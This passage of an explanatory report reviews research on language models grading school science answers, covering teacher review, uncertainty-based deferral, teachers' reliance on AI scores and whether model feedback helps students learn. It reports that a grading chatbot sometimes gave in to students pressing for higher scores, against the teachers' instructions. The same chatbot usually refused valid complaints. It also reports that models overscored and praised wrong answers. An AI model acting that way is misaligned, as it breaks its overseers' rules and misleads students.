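These times leave out writing and testing the prompt. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be time-consuming and leave testing whether it reduces teachers' workload to future work. When they used it in four classrooms, students got feedback within hours instead of weeks, but this comparison was with the researchers' own earlier scoring, not with a teacher's.

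*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* provides a little more evidence. In the study, GPT-4o scored middle- and high-school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With people overseeing the work, its kappa with human scorers was 0.73 to 0.75 and total hours of labour fell. When the researchers removed both the context from the prompts and the human oversight, kappa dropped to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Because they changed both at once, the drop doesn't show how much the oversight contributed.

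### What each arrangement is good for

Having the teacher confirm every score suits a small class or an important question. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes FeedbackWriter, a program designed for this arrangement, which researchers tried with 11 teaching assistants and 354 students in an economics course. The program assesses whether an essay meets each line of the rubric, drafts feedback and highlights the sentences it identifies as relevant. The teaching assistant can reject the assessment, edit the feedback or write new feedback. Highlighting probably makes checking faster, but it could lead a hurried marker to overlook evidence elsewhere in the essay.

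A teacher who checks a random sample of the model's scores will correct few errors, because most of them are in the answers the teacher doesn't read. The sample is mainly useful for showing whether the model is generally too harsh or too generous. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven current models graded 56 student projects on a 100-point scale, and all seven gave lower marks on average than the teaching assistants had. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10 points lower and GPT-6 Sol averaged 48 points lower.

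Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. The model distinguished better projects from worse ones reasonably well but applied a much stricter standard. A teacher who scored ten random projects would quickly notice the gap. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because they used a slightly different rubric and had no report of what happened when the students' code ran.

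If a sample shows that kind of bias, the teacher should revise the prompt and rescore every answer. Correcting only the sampled scores would give the students in the sample more generous marks than everyone else.

Using the model as a second reader saves no time, but it can catch mistakes a tired teacher makes. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends this role after comparing GPT models with a human grader. The models' scores correlated strongly with the human scores, especially when the prompt included template answers, but enough discrepancies remained that the researchers advised against replacing the grader. The extra work is easier to justify for an exam than for a formative question, where the teacher may have only one evening before the next lesson.

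### Picking doubtful answers by repeated scoring

Having the teacher read only the doubtful answers is worthwhile if the software can find the answers the model probably scored wrong. The usual method is to run the same prompt several times and see whether the scores agree. The temperature must be above 0, because at 0 the runs nearly always agree, even when the score is wrong.

There are several ways to turn the runs into a measure of doubt. Suppose a model scores two answers five times each, on a scale from 0 to 3:

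| | Scores in five runs | Share of runs giving the commonest score | Entropy | Lead of the commonest score over the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 0.97 | 20 points |
| Answer B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 60% | 1.37 | 40 points |

The two answers are equally doubtful when measured by the share of runs. B is more doubtful when measured by entropy because its scores are more spread out. This entropy uses the same formula as semantic entropy but groups the runs by score. A is more doubtful when measured by the lead because its runs are split between two scores.

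Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 such measures across 14 models and 14 sets of answers, several from school science. Entropy ranked best on average at telling right scores from wrong ones, with the share of runs close behind. These simple measures usually did better than more elaborate ones that compare the model's written reasons.

No measure was best everywhere, though, and the rankings changed more from question to question than from model to model. In a closer look at two public datasets, comparing the written reasons worked better for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model in the benchmark. The researchers suggest that its explanations were coherent enough for differences between them to be meaningful. The share of runs is a sensible default for teachers because they can calculate it without special software.

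When a model scores the same answer several times with an analytic rubric, comparing the subscores is better than comparing the totals. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) compared subscores across five runs per answer. If one run gives a student the first and third points and another gives the first and second, both totals are 2, but the runs differ on what the student understands.

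### Results of the deferral study

Deng and colleagues tested how much a teacher would gain from this kind of sorting. Qwen 2.5 scored each answer ten times, and the software kept the score only if a large enough share of the runs agreed. Otherwise it deferred the answer, leaving it for a person to score. The researchers raised the required share from 55% to 95%.

They did this with sets of two, three and five labels. The two labels were "correct" and "incorrect". The five included "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". These are the results for two and five labels:

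| | Two labels, 55% required | Two labels, 95% required | Five labels, 55% required | Five labels, 95% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the model scored | 98.2% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 54% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 77.4% | 81.1% | 59.3% | 64.1% |
| Out of 120 answers, left for the teacher | 2 | 17 | 9 | 55 |
| Out of 120 answers, scored wrong by the model | 27 | 19 | 45 | 23 |

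The last two rows apply the published percentages to 120 answers. With two labels, the stricter rule sends the teacher 15 more answers and prevents about seven errors. Nearly half of these extra answers therefore had wrong scores, compared with 23% of answers generally, so the rule does find answers that are more likely to be scored wrongly. However, the 103 answers left to the model still include 19 wrong scores, an error rate of 18.9%.

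With five labels, the stricter rule sends the teacher 46 or 47 more answers and prevents about 22 errors, since nearly half of the extra answers again had wrong labels. But the model was wrong about 41% of the time, so a random batch of the same size would have contained almost as many errors. Most of the improvement came from the teacher reading more answers.

Deng and colleagues tested only one model. Newer models are more accurate, but repeated runs may still give the same wrong score.

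Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, found that a model often gives the same wrong score each time it grades an answer. Seven open models each scored short science answers and longer chemistry answers five times. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, but roughly a quarter of the majority scores were wrong. Even if every split vote produced a wrong score, about one in six of the unanimous scores must also have been wrong.

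### Asking the model how confident it is

Another method is to have the model rate its confidence along with the score. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 10 and compared them with how often the scores were right. The ratings were off by an average of 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.229 for the share of five runs that agreed, and they required only one run.

Confidence is still an error-prone way to find wrong scores. When one right score was compared with one wrong score, the best-calibrated model reported higher confidence in the right one about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The models also rarely reported low confidence. When the researchers combined stated confidence with a measure based on word probabilities, 86% of the values were above 0.8. A teacher who asked to see every answer with confidence below 5 out of 10 might get almost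 none. It is better to rank the answers by confidence and read the lowest 20, whatever their values.

The researchers also calculated what share of answers a school could leave to the model if it accepted an error rate of only 5%. The highest share they found was 19.5%. Out of 120 answers, the model could score about 23 and the teacher would have to read the other 97, which may be too small a saving to justify using the model.

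### Using several models or prompts

Different models may make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can reveal errors that would not show up in repeated runs of one model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 46 graduate students' answers to 130 questions in a programming course. Three small models scored each answer 20 times. The researchers set the threshold for treating an answer as doubtful on one assignment and tested it on the other four.

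The researchers simulated the teacher's part by replacing doubtful scores with scores that four human graders had already given. This reduced manual grading time by 40% to 90%, based on times recorded while the graders worked. Combining three models identified errors better than using one, and 70% to 90% of the resulting grades fell within the range of the human graders' own grades.

These results are much better than those of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, but Korthals and colleagues compared final grades. Final grades average over many questions, so errors on individual answers could partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't help a science teacher who wants to know what a student understood about one diagram.

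This method also could not correct some of the errors. The models tended to score too low, and taking the most common of 20 scores reduced this bias without removing it. If every run misapplies a rule in the same way, the scores agree and the software does not flag the answer. Rewording the rule can be more effective. When Korthals and colleagues clarified a rule about division by zero, the share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%.

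They also suggest that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might make human checking unnecessary. That may be true for some questions, but newer models marked the data science projects harshly, which is a good reason to test it first.

### Partly correct answers that look fully correct

Another option is for the teacher to read every answer the model gave a middling score, since models tend to be least accurate on partly correct answers. But because the teacher has to sort by the model's score, this can miss partly correct answers that the model scored too high or too low.

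Suppose a question is worth four points and the teacher reads only the answers the model scored 1, 2 or 3. One student's answer deserves 2, but the model misses an error in it and gives 4. The teacher doesn't read that answer, and the student is told it is fully correct. Running the model again doesn't help if it misses the same error every time.

When Deng and colleagues used five labels, the most common errors were labeling "partially correct" answers "correct" and the reverse. The model was also more lenient overall than the human scorers.

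Teachers can catch these mistakes by reading some of the answers that look safe. If 40 students got full marks and five of them didn't deserve it, a random sample of ten of those answers would include at least one of the five about 78% of the time. Finding one is enough to make the teacher check the rest.

A teacher with half an hour for 120 answers could combine these methods:

1. Score ten random answers before looking at the model's scores, to see whether its standard is right.
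2. Read the ten answers with the most disagreement between runs or the lowest stated confidence.
3. Read ten random answers from those that got full marks without any sign of doubt.

Nobody has tested this split. The teacher spends less time on doubtful answers than in the studies, because those answers contain only some of the errors.

### A multi-agent framework for middle-school chemistry

*An Artificial Intelligence‐Enhanced Assessment Framework* (2026), published in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, reports the most encouraging results from school science. Its "multi-agent" system uses several model graders to score answers, explain the scores and estimate their uncertainty. The researchers tested it on chemistry answers from 834 middle-school students, using a rubric with yes-or-no decisions.

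The full system was 94% accurate, compared with 78% for a single grader using the original rubric. High-confidence scores were largely correct, while low-confidence scores were often wrong. The system's confidence also tended to be low on the same answers that human scorers were uncertain about. The researchers propose that teachers review the low-confidence scores and leave the rest to the system.

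The rise of 16 percentage points in agreement should not be credited entirely to having several graders, because the researchers also revised the rubric, improved the prompts, and drew on insights from human scorers who had seen the model's reasons. If any of the human scores changed as a result, agreement could have risen partly because those scores had moved closer to the model's.

A poster by Shin, Xing and colleagues (2025), *Developing a Generative AI Framework for Analyzing Student Responses*, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work and gives a better idea of what voting alone achieved. GPT-4o-mini scored 834 answers with four versions of a prompt, which differed in their examples and in whether to credit ideas the student seemed to have but didn't state. An answer earned the point if at least three versions awarded it. On the part of the rubric about core science ideas,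 accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

On the part that combined core ideas with scientific practices, voting reduced undeserved points from 12 to 3, but the number of deserved points that the model withheld stayed at 96. The four prompts seem to have been too strict in the same way, and voting can't correct an error that all the prompts share.

*An AI Framework for Identifying Uncertainty and Weaknesses in Written Responses*, which seems to describe the same framework, covers 837 middle-school and 90 elementary students and reports an average accuracy of 86%. A teacher trying something similar should probably expect accuracy closer to 86% than to 94%, at least before revising the rubric.

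Shin and colleagues also read the answers that received different scores under the four prompts. Many were unclear or contradicted themselves. The researchers suggest telling students that their answer is ambiguous instead of giving it an unreliable score. This makes sense during a unit because the student can quickly explain what they meant. If "the third rule" could refer to two different things, for example, neither the teacher nor another 20 runs of the model can establish which one the student meant.

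### Whether teachers correct the scores they see

All of these arrangements assume that a teacher who looks at a wrong score will fix it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in PNAS Nexus, reports a randomised experiment that tested this assumption with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. According to PsyPost, the teachers graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague.

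When the score was too harsh, teachers' grades were further from the fair grade if the score was labelled as AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* puts the difference at 22%. In the underlying figures, reported by Silicon Canals after examining the paper's tables, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade of 8 with the human label and 0.30 points further away with the AI label.

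When the displayed score was too generous, the AI label had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction. The gap was 1.93 points with the human label and about 1.82 with the AI label. Teachers tended to raise grades with either label, which brought their grades closer to the fair grade when the displayed score was too low and further from it when the score was too high.

So the label matters, but teachers' grades were well away from the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had given the score. The comparison between labels doesn't show how much seeing a score changes teachers' grades compared with seeing none. It also used badly wrong scores, and smaller errors may be harder to notice.

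Teachers in this experiment were less willing to correct overly harsh scores when the scores came from AI. If a model marks too harshly, this makes it harder to rely on teachers to confirm every score.

It isn't clear what would help. According to EducationHQ, the Greek study's researchers are considering testing simple, low-cost ways to change how teachers use AI tools. An explanation might make an error easier to spot or make a wrong score more persuasive. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered online experiment with school teachers, was designed to compare these possibilities by having teachers grade short pieces of student work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade plus some context and a one-sentence reason.

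Until there is better evidence, the safest approach is for teachers to score an answer before seeing the model's score. This takes longer than confirming the model's score, so it works best for a sample of answers or for those whose scores are in doubt. Schools can also test how carefully teachers check the displayed scores by including a few that are known to be wrong.

### What two experienced teachers wanted

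Cohn and colleagues interviewed the two teachers who reviewed GPT-4's scoring of the answers about Taylor's diagram. Each had taught the SPICE unit for more than five years, and the answers came from their own students.

The two teachers were less interested in how to divide the scoring than in what would happen afterwards. Both wanted the model to alert them to students who needed support and to suggest next steps, such as topics to study. One imagined an alert with the message "here's a place to grow this kid's knowledge," and thought the model could eventually ask the student a question that would open a discussion.

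A scoring system needs to show the teacher the misconceptions it finds in answers it scored with confidence, as well as the answers whose scores are in doubt. If a student writes that the ground can absorb more water than fell as rain, the model may correctly give no points in every run. The student needs help, but a system that flags only doubtful scores would not show the teacher this answer.

Both teachers saw the model as a first step that would identify students who needed attention and leave the teacher to decide what to do. One described its role as "not replacing what the teacher does, just doing the legwork." But this teacher also recognised that nobody can write individual feedback for every student on every task, and wanted the model to give students feedback directly when the teacher couldn't.

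One of the teachers also thought that a model might avoid the bias that comes from knowing a student. A model that receives only the text of an answer can't fill gaps in it with what the student said earlier. It can still be unfair in other ways, for example by giving students who write poorly lower scores than their answers deserve. Bias from knowing the student may also return when a teacher reviews the scores with the students' names attached. *Teacher Biases and AI*, another registered experiment, is designed to test whether access to AI reduces or increases differences in the marks teachers give to the same work under different names.

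Two interviews can show what some teachers want and raise ideas the researchers hadn't considered, but not how common those wishes are. These two teachers knew the unit unusually well and spoke almost entirely about benefits. Someone teaching it for the first time might want more help with the science and be less able to spot a wrong explanation. The interviews also took place outside live lessons, so they don't show whether a teacher with 26 students would have time to act on the alerts.

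### Legal duties

In the European Union, the law partly determines how teachers and models can divide the scoring. As Korthals and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act classifies AI grading as high risk and requires human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, so a school can't assume that formative scoring is exempt. The oversight rules also mention the danger of relying too much on a system's output, which the Greek experiment found with harsh scores. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as education, and to August 2, 2028 for other high-risk systems.

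Privacy law applies however a teacher divides the scoring. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits what schools may disclose from student records without consent. In the UK, data protection law covers any work that someone could trace to a particular student. A teacher should therefore use a school-approved tool and remove names before submitting answers, including any within the answers.

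## What students gain from the model's scores and explanations

A score on a formative question is useful only if someone acts on it. *From Misconceptions to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about lists of misconceptions, which help only when they inform a student's revision or a teacher's next decision. For students to benefit directly from a model grader, its explanations must be correct, and students must use them and learn from them. Most studies measure only one of these three conditions.

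### Whether the explanations are correct

In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on 207 middle-school students' answers to a chemistry question. The question gave a table of the flammability, density and volume of four gases and asked which could be the same substance. The answer is A and D, which both burn and have the same density. One student chose A and B "because they both share the same properties". GPT-5.1 wrote that A and B differ in both flammability and density and added a question about which gases match, so the student would have had to return to the table to find the answer.

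GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on each answer twice, once using experts' rubric for the question and once using a rubric it had derived from a general account of how students learn to support claims with evidence. Two people rated the 414 pieces of feedback and found no scientific errors. The feedback also scored close to the maximum for responding to the student's answer and for giving clear guidance on how to improve. The lowest ratings, 1.61 and 1.53 out of 2, were for prompting students to reflect on their thinking. Neither rubric produced significantly better feedback, but most ratings were so high that a difference would have been hard to detect.

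Finding no errors in 414 texts suggests an error rate below about 1%, at least for this question. The study shows that GPT-5.1 can write good feedback, but not whether students benefit from it, because the students never saw it.

### Why undeserved credit matters

Feedback can also mislead by praising a wrong answer. On the Debugging Task, GPT-4 gave a point to the student who wrote about "the third rule", and its explanation confirmed that the student had found an error. But taken literally, the student's change would make the ground absorb all the rain, even beyond its absorption limit. A student who read this feedback could conclude that a surface can absorb more than its limit.

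Cohn and colleagues report that much of GPT-4's disagreement with the human scorers was overscoring, meaning that it gave credit the scorers had withheld. They warn that overscoring could reinforce misconceptions that last into later lessons. Students are also less likely to report it, since they have more reason to reread the explanation and complain when they lose a point they deserved.

The SPICE studies didn't test whether undeserved credit made misconceptions last longer. Several current models marked data science projects far more harshly than teaching assistants did, so not every model is too generous.

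### What 23 students thought

Cohn and colleagues showed one class of 23 sixth-graders GPT-4's scores and explanations for their answers about Taylor's diagram, then surveyed them. Fourteen students (61%) found GPT-4's responses helpful, and 15 (65%) were confident that a language model would grade their future work accurately. With a sample this small, the share of similar students who would find the responses helpful could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%.

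Students most often praised the explanations of why they had gained or lost points. One said, "I didn't realize that I wrote rainfall instead of runoff." That student had probably made a slip and could correct it immediately.

Students' biggest complaint was that the feedback didn't explain in enough detail how to improve a wrong answer. Some wanted to see an example of a better answer. Others found the tone harsh or the text long and repetitive, and several wanted more on what they had done right. Four students couldn't name anything the model had done well.

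The model's explanations could be shorter and still give more detail if they repeated less of the rubric and focused more on what the student should do next. The researchers also plan to show an ideal answer beside each explanation.

Some students who thought their scores were too low still said they would trust a model to grade future work. Trust is therefore a poor guide to whether students think their scores are accurate, let alone whether the scores are accurate. The survey didn't ask students to revise their answers, so it can't show whether those who found the feedback helpful could use it.

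### Discussing the score with Inquizzitor

The same research group then built Inquizzitor, a chatbot that lets students discuss their scores. The 104 Nashville sixth-graders in the group's later SPICE study used it before Cohn and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. When a student asked about a lost point or how to improve, the chatbot had access to the student's answer, the rubric, and GPT-4o's scores and reasons.

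The researchers instructed Inquizzitor to focus on what each student was ready to learn next, to be encouraging, and to suggest specific steps. Teachers had asked that the chatbot write readable replies, keep students on task, and refuse requests to change scores.

To find out how well it followed these instructions, the researchers analysed 288 conversations containing 3,413 replies. A formula measured readability, and OpenAI's o3 judged the rest. For each of the five criteria that o3 judged, two researchers checked a sample of 50 replies, and their weighted kappa with o3 was between 0.79 and 0.93. The average reply was at a US sixth- to seventh-grade reading level. The table shows the results for the three teaching instructions:

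| | Rules task | Debugging task | Engineering task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply suited what the student was ready to learn | 59% | 66% | 62% |
| First reply was pitched wrongly | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Reply explicitly praised or encouraged the student | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Reply gave a specific next step | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Reply gave no next step | 53% | 51% | 57% |

The remaining first replies covered something the student had already mastered. This happened in about a third of conversations on the engineering task.

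The lack of next steps is a more serious weakness because students in the earlier survey had complained about the same thing. The researchers conclude that Inquizzitor often gave vague suggestions and answered questions without connecting them to what the student should do next. Not every reply needs a next step. One student who asked the chatbot to name a basketball player, for example, mainly needed to be brought back to the task.

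Many students tried to talk the chatbot, Inquizzitor, into a higher score. The researchers report that it changed the score in less than 1% of its replies, but that figure includes conversations where nobody asked for a higher score. Based on the published percentages, Inquizzitor replied to attempts to raise a score roughly 365 times and changed the score in about 25 of those replies, or 7%. No attempt succeeded on the engineering task, the last of the three.

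The model should refuse to change a score only if the score is correct. With the final prompts, GPT-4o gave a different score from the human scorers on 14 of 50 test answers to the rules task, 11 of 50 to the debugging task and 7 of 50 to the engineering task. Most of these errors were probably small, but the model would usually have refused a student with a valid complaint. The researchers plan to add a way to check such complaints. Until then, students need an easy way to bring a disputed score to the teacher.

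On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the chatbot 4.03 for enjoyment, 3.90 for accuracy, 3.82 for helpfulness and 3.48 for trust in its grading. The study did not measure whether they learned more.

*CoTAL* promises an analysis of learning gains in four follow-up classrooms of about 26 students each, apparently the same 104 students. The Inquizzitor paper doesn't include that analysis, and neither does *Clayton Cohn* (2026), Vanderbilt University's August account of the project, which covers scoring accuracy and students' comments.

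The group's next chatbot, Copa, helped 33 pairs of high-school students with physics over six weeks. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (2026) examines how well Copa adapted to students and whether they relied on it less as they improved. Vanderbilt University reports that students relied on it less and attributes this to growing confidence. They might also have lost interest in it, and only a comparison group or a test without Copa could help distinguish these explanations.

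### Whether students revise their answers

Much of what researchers know about students' use of automated science feedback comes from older software. In *Assessing and Guiding Student Science Learning with Pedagogically Informed Natural Language Processing*, Linn and Gerard review 13 studies that used WISE, a free online platform for science units. ETS's c-rater-ML, trained on at least 1,000 scored answers per question, rated each student's explanation from 1 to 5. WISE then showed the student guidance that people had written for that score.

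In one unit, students described a drug that would stop cancer cells from dividing. A student who explained one of the three key ideas got encouragement, a question about which cell function the drug should stop and why, a link to an animation of cell division, and a request to revise the answer. The guidance didn't give the answer away because it was meant to help students find the missing idea in the evidence.

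Many students made little use of automated guidance. In one study, more than half of those who received it either left their answer alone or made only surface changes. At one school in another study, 73% of students didn't revise at all.

*Revisions in Scientific Explanations Using Automated Feedback* (Cang, 2023) gives several reasons from earlier research. Some students find the guidance hard to understand or don't trust it, and others don't know enough science to act on it. Students also tend to think of revising as adding ideas, so they may put a correct sentence next to a wrong one without noticing the conflict.

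Tansomboon, Gerard and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Automated Guidance to Promote Productive Revision of Science Explanations*, tested whether students would make better use of guidance if they knew it responded to their own answer. They randomly assigned 482 sixth-graders to two versions of a unit on heat. Students had to explain whether a metal, wooden or plastic spoon would feel hottest after sitting in hot water. Both groups received the same scientific guidance, but one group also saw their names in it, an animation explaining how the computer had read their answer, and a comment on their progress.

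The results cover only 323 students because of absences. Linn and Gerard report that the group with the extra information improved their explanations more during the unit. The two groups scored about the same on the final test overall, but among students who started with little knowledge of the topic, those who got the extra information scored significantly higher. Teachers could easily copy this change, since a sentence quoting the student's own words would serve much the same purpose.

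A teacher's involvement can also help. Gerard, Kidron and Linn (2019), in *Guiding Collaborative Revision of Science Explanations*, studied a teacher who built on the automated guidance when talking to pairs of students. Every pair revised both of the unit's explanations twice. On the test after the unit, students who revised made more substantial changes than before the unit, but the share who revised remained small.

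### Whether better revisions lead to more learning

A student can improve an answer by following instructions and still be unable to explain the idea a month later. The WISE studies are useful here because many of them measured both the revision and a test at the end of the unit. These are some of the comparisons that Linn and Gerard summarise, where "WISE guidance" means the kind that sends students back to the evidence:

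| Comparison | Revised answers during the unit | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| WISE guidance or a general instruction to review the material | WISE guidance better | No difference |
| WISE guidance assigned by the computer or by a teacher | No difference | No difference |
| WISE guidance or being told the right answer | Being told slightly better, but not significantly | WISE guidance better, including on a delayed test |
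| WISE guidance with or without alerts to the teacher | Alerts helped students who knew least in one school, but not in another | Same pattern |

In the first comparison, students who wrote better revisions did no better on the later test. In the third, the approach that looked slightly better during the unit led to worse results on later tests. An improved answer is therefore weak evidence of learning, especially if the feedback supplied the improvement.

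SPICE students asked to see an ideal answer, and the plan is to show them one. It might help them see what they had missed, but those who see it before revising may copy it. Teachers could wait to show it until students have revised.

Two of the WISE studies found that the accuracy of the automated score made no difference to the results. The guidance students received may have limited the harm from undeserved credit. For the cancer question, irrelevant and incorrect answers got the same guidance, and even a student with all three key ideas had to consider something further. A score one level too high would still have sent most students back to useful evidence. An undeserved point could do more harm if the model only tells the student that the answer is correct.

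How students revise also seems to matter. After one round of guidance in a photosynthesis unit, 181 students connected a new idea to their explanation. Their scores on a related question rose by an average of 0.81 points from the test before the unit to the test after it, while the 159 students who added a separate idea or changed nothing gained 0.43. The researchers didn't assign students to revise in these ways, so some of the gap may exist because the students who connected ideas were already more motivated or better at science.

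The WISE team built the Annotator to show students what a good revision looks like. Students use it to place labels such as "Think about plate density" where an explanation needs work. In an earlier experiment, one round with the Annotator and one round of guidance led to better revisions than two rounds of guidance, including on a revision question in the final test.

In a later experiment, 678 seventh-graders labelled either a fictional student's explanation of how a mountain formed or their own. They then revised their own explanation, received automated guidance and revised again. On the five-point scale, explanations improved by an average of 0.40 in the first group and 0.37 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came before the automated guidance, which added only 0.13 and 0.07 respectively. These figures may understate the value of the guidance,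 because students had already had a chance to make the easiest improvements. All the students used the Annotator and received guidance, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved if simply asked to revise.

In *Automated, Adaptive Guidance for K-12 Education*, Gerard, Matuk and colleagues combined 24 comparisons of automated guidance with ordinary teaching. They found that automated guidance was significantly more effective, particularly for students with little prior knowledge. This is good evidence that feedback from a computer can help school students. It doesn't show that a language model's feedback would work as well, because the analysis covers earlier systems with different kinds of guidance.

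Newer software can respond to particular ideas in an answer as well as to its overall level. In *A Comparison of Responsive and General Guidance to Promote Learning*, Gerard, Linn and Holtmann (2024) randomly assigned 507 students in an online science dialogue to receive either general guidance or guidance based on the ideas they had expressed. More students added accurate new ideas when the guidance responded to what they had said. This result comes from the dialogue, when the guidance was still available, so it doesn't show how much students remembered.

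### Trials of feedback from language models

Several studies of language-model feedback were done in subjects other than science. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-graders who were learning English. Some received feedback from a language model on their essays, and the rest received only a general instruction to revise.

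The feedback improved students' revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, so the average student who received it did better than about 58% of those who didn't. Students who received it also rated the help as more useful, by 1.19 standard deviations, which would put the average student above about 88% of the comparison group. Anyone judging the feedback by students' opinions alone would have greatly overestimated how effective it was.

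Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran the FeedbackWriter trial in economics. The model's suggestions went to teaching assistants instead of directly to students, so the trial tested human markers working with a model, and its results can't be credited to the model alone.

The title of *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), a study of tutors in training, suggests that it also matters whether students choose to use the feedback. But comparing people who use feedback with those who don't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

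*It's Complicated* (2026) shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. In a programming course, students who got feedback from a language model were more likely to get their next submission right in several comparisons, but less likely in others. Students who had received feedback earlier were also less likely to solve the related part of the final project. But the two groups already differed on project steps they had begun before receiving any feedback, so this doesn't mean that the feedback harmed the students who received it.

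A better test for school science would randomly give some students the model's explanation and others a plain request to revise. A few weeks later, everyone would answer a new question about the same idea. For SPICE, the new question could describe a different surface and a different amount of rain. Students would have to answer it without help, because in a programming study that Cohn and colleagues cite, learning gains disappeared once the model's feedback was gone.

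Such a trial would need about 870 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, the size Meyer and colleagues found for revisions. It would need more if whole classes received the same treatment. A trial that split the 104 Inquizzitor students into two groups would have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.55 standard deviations or larger.
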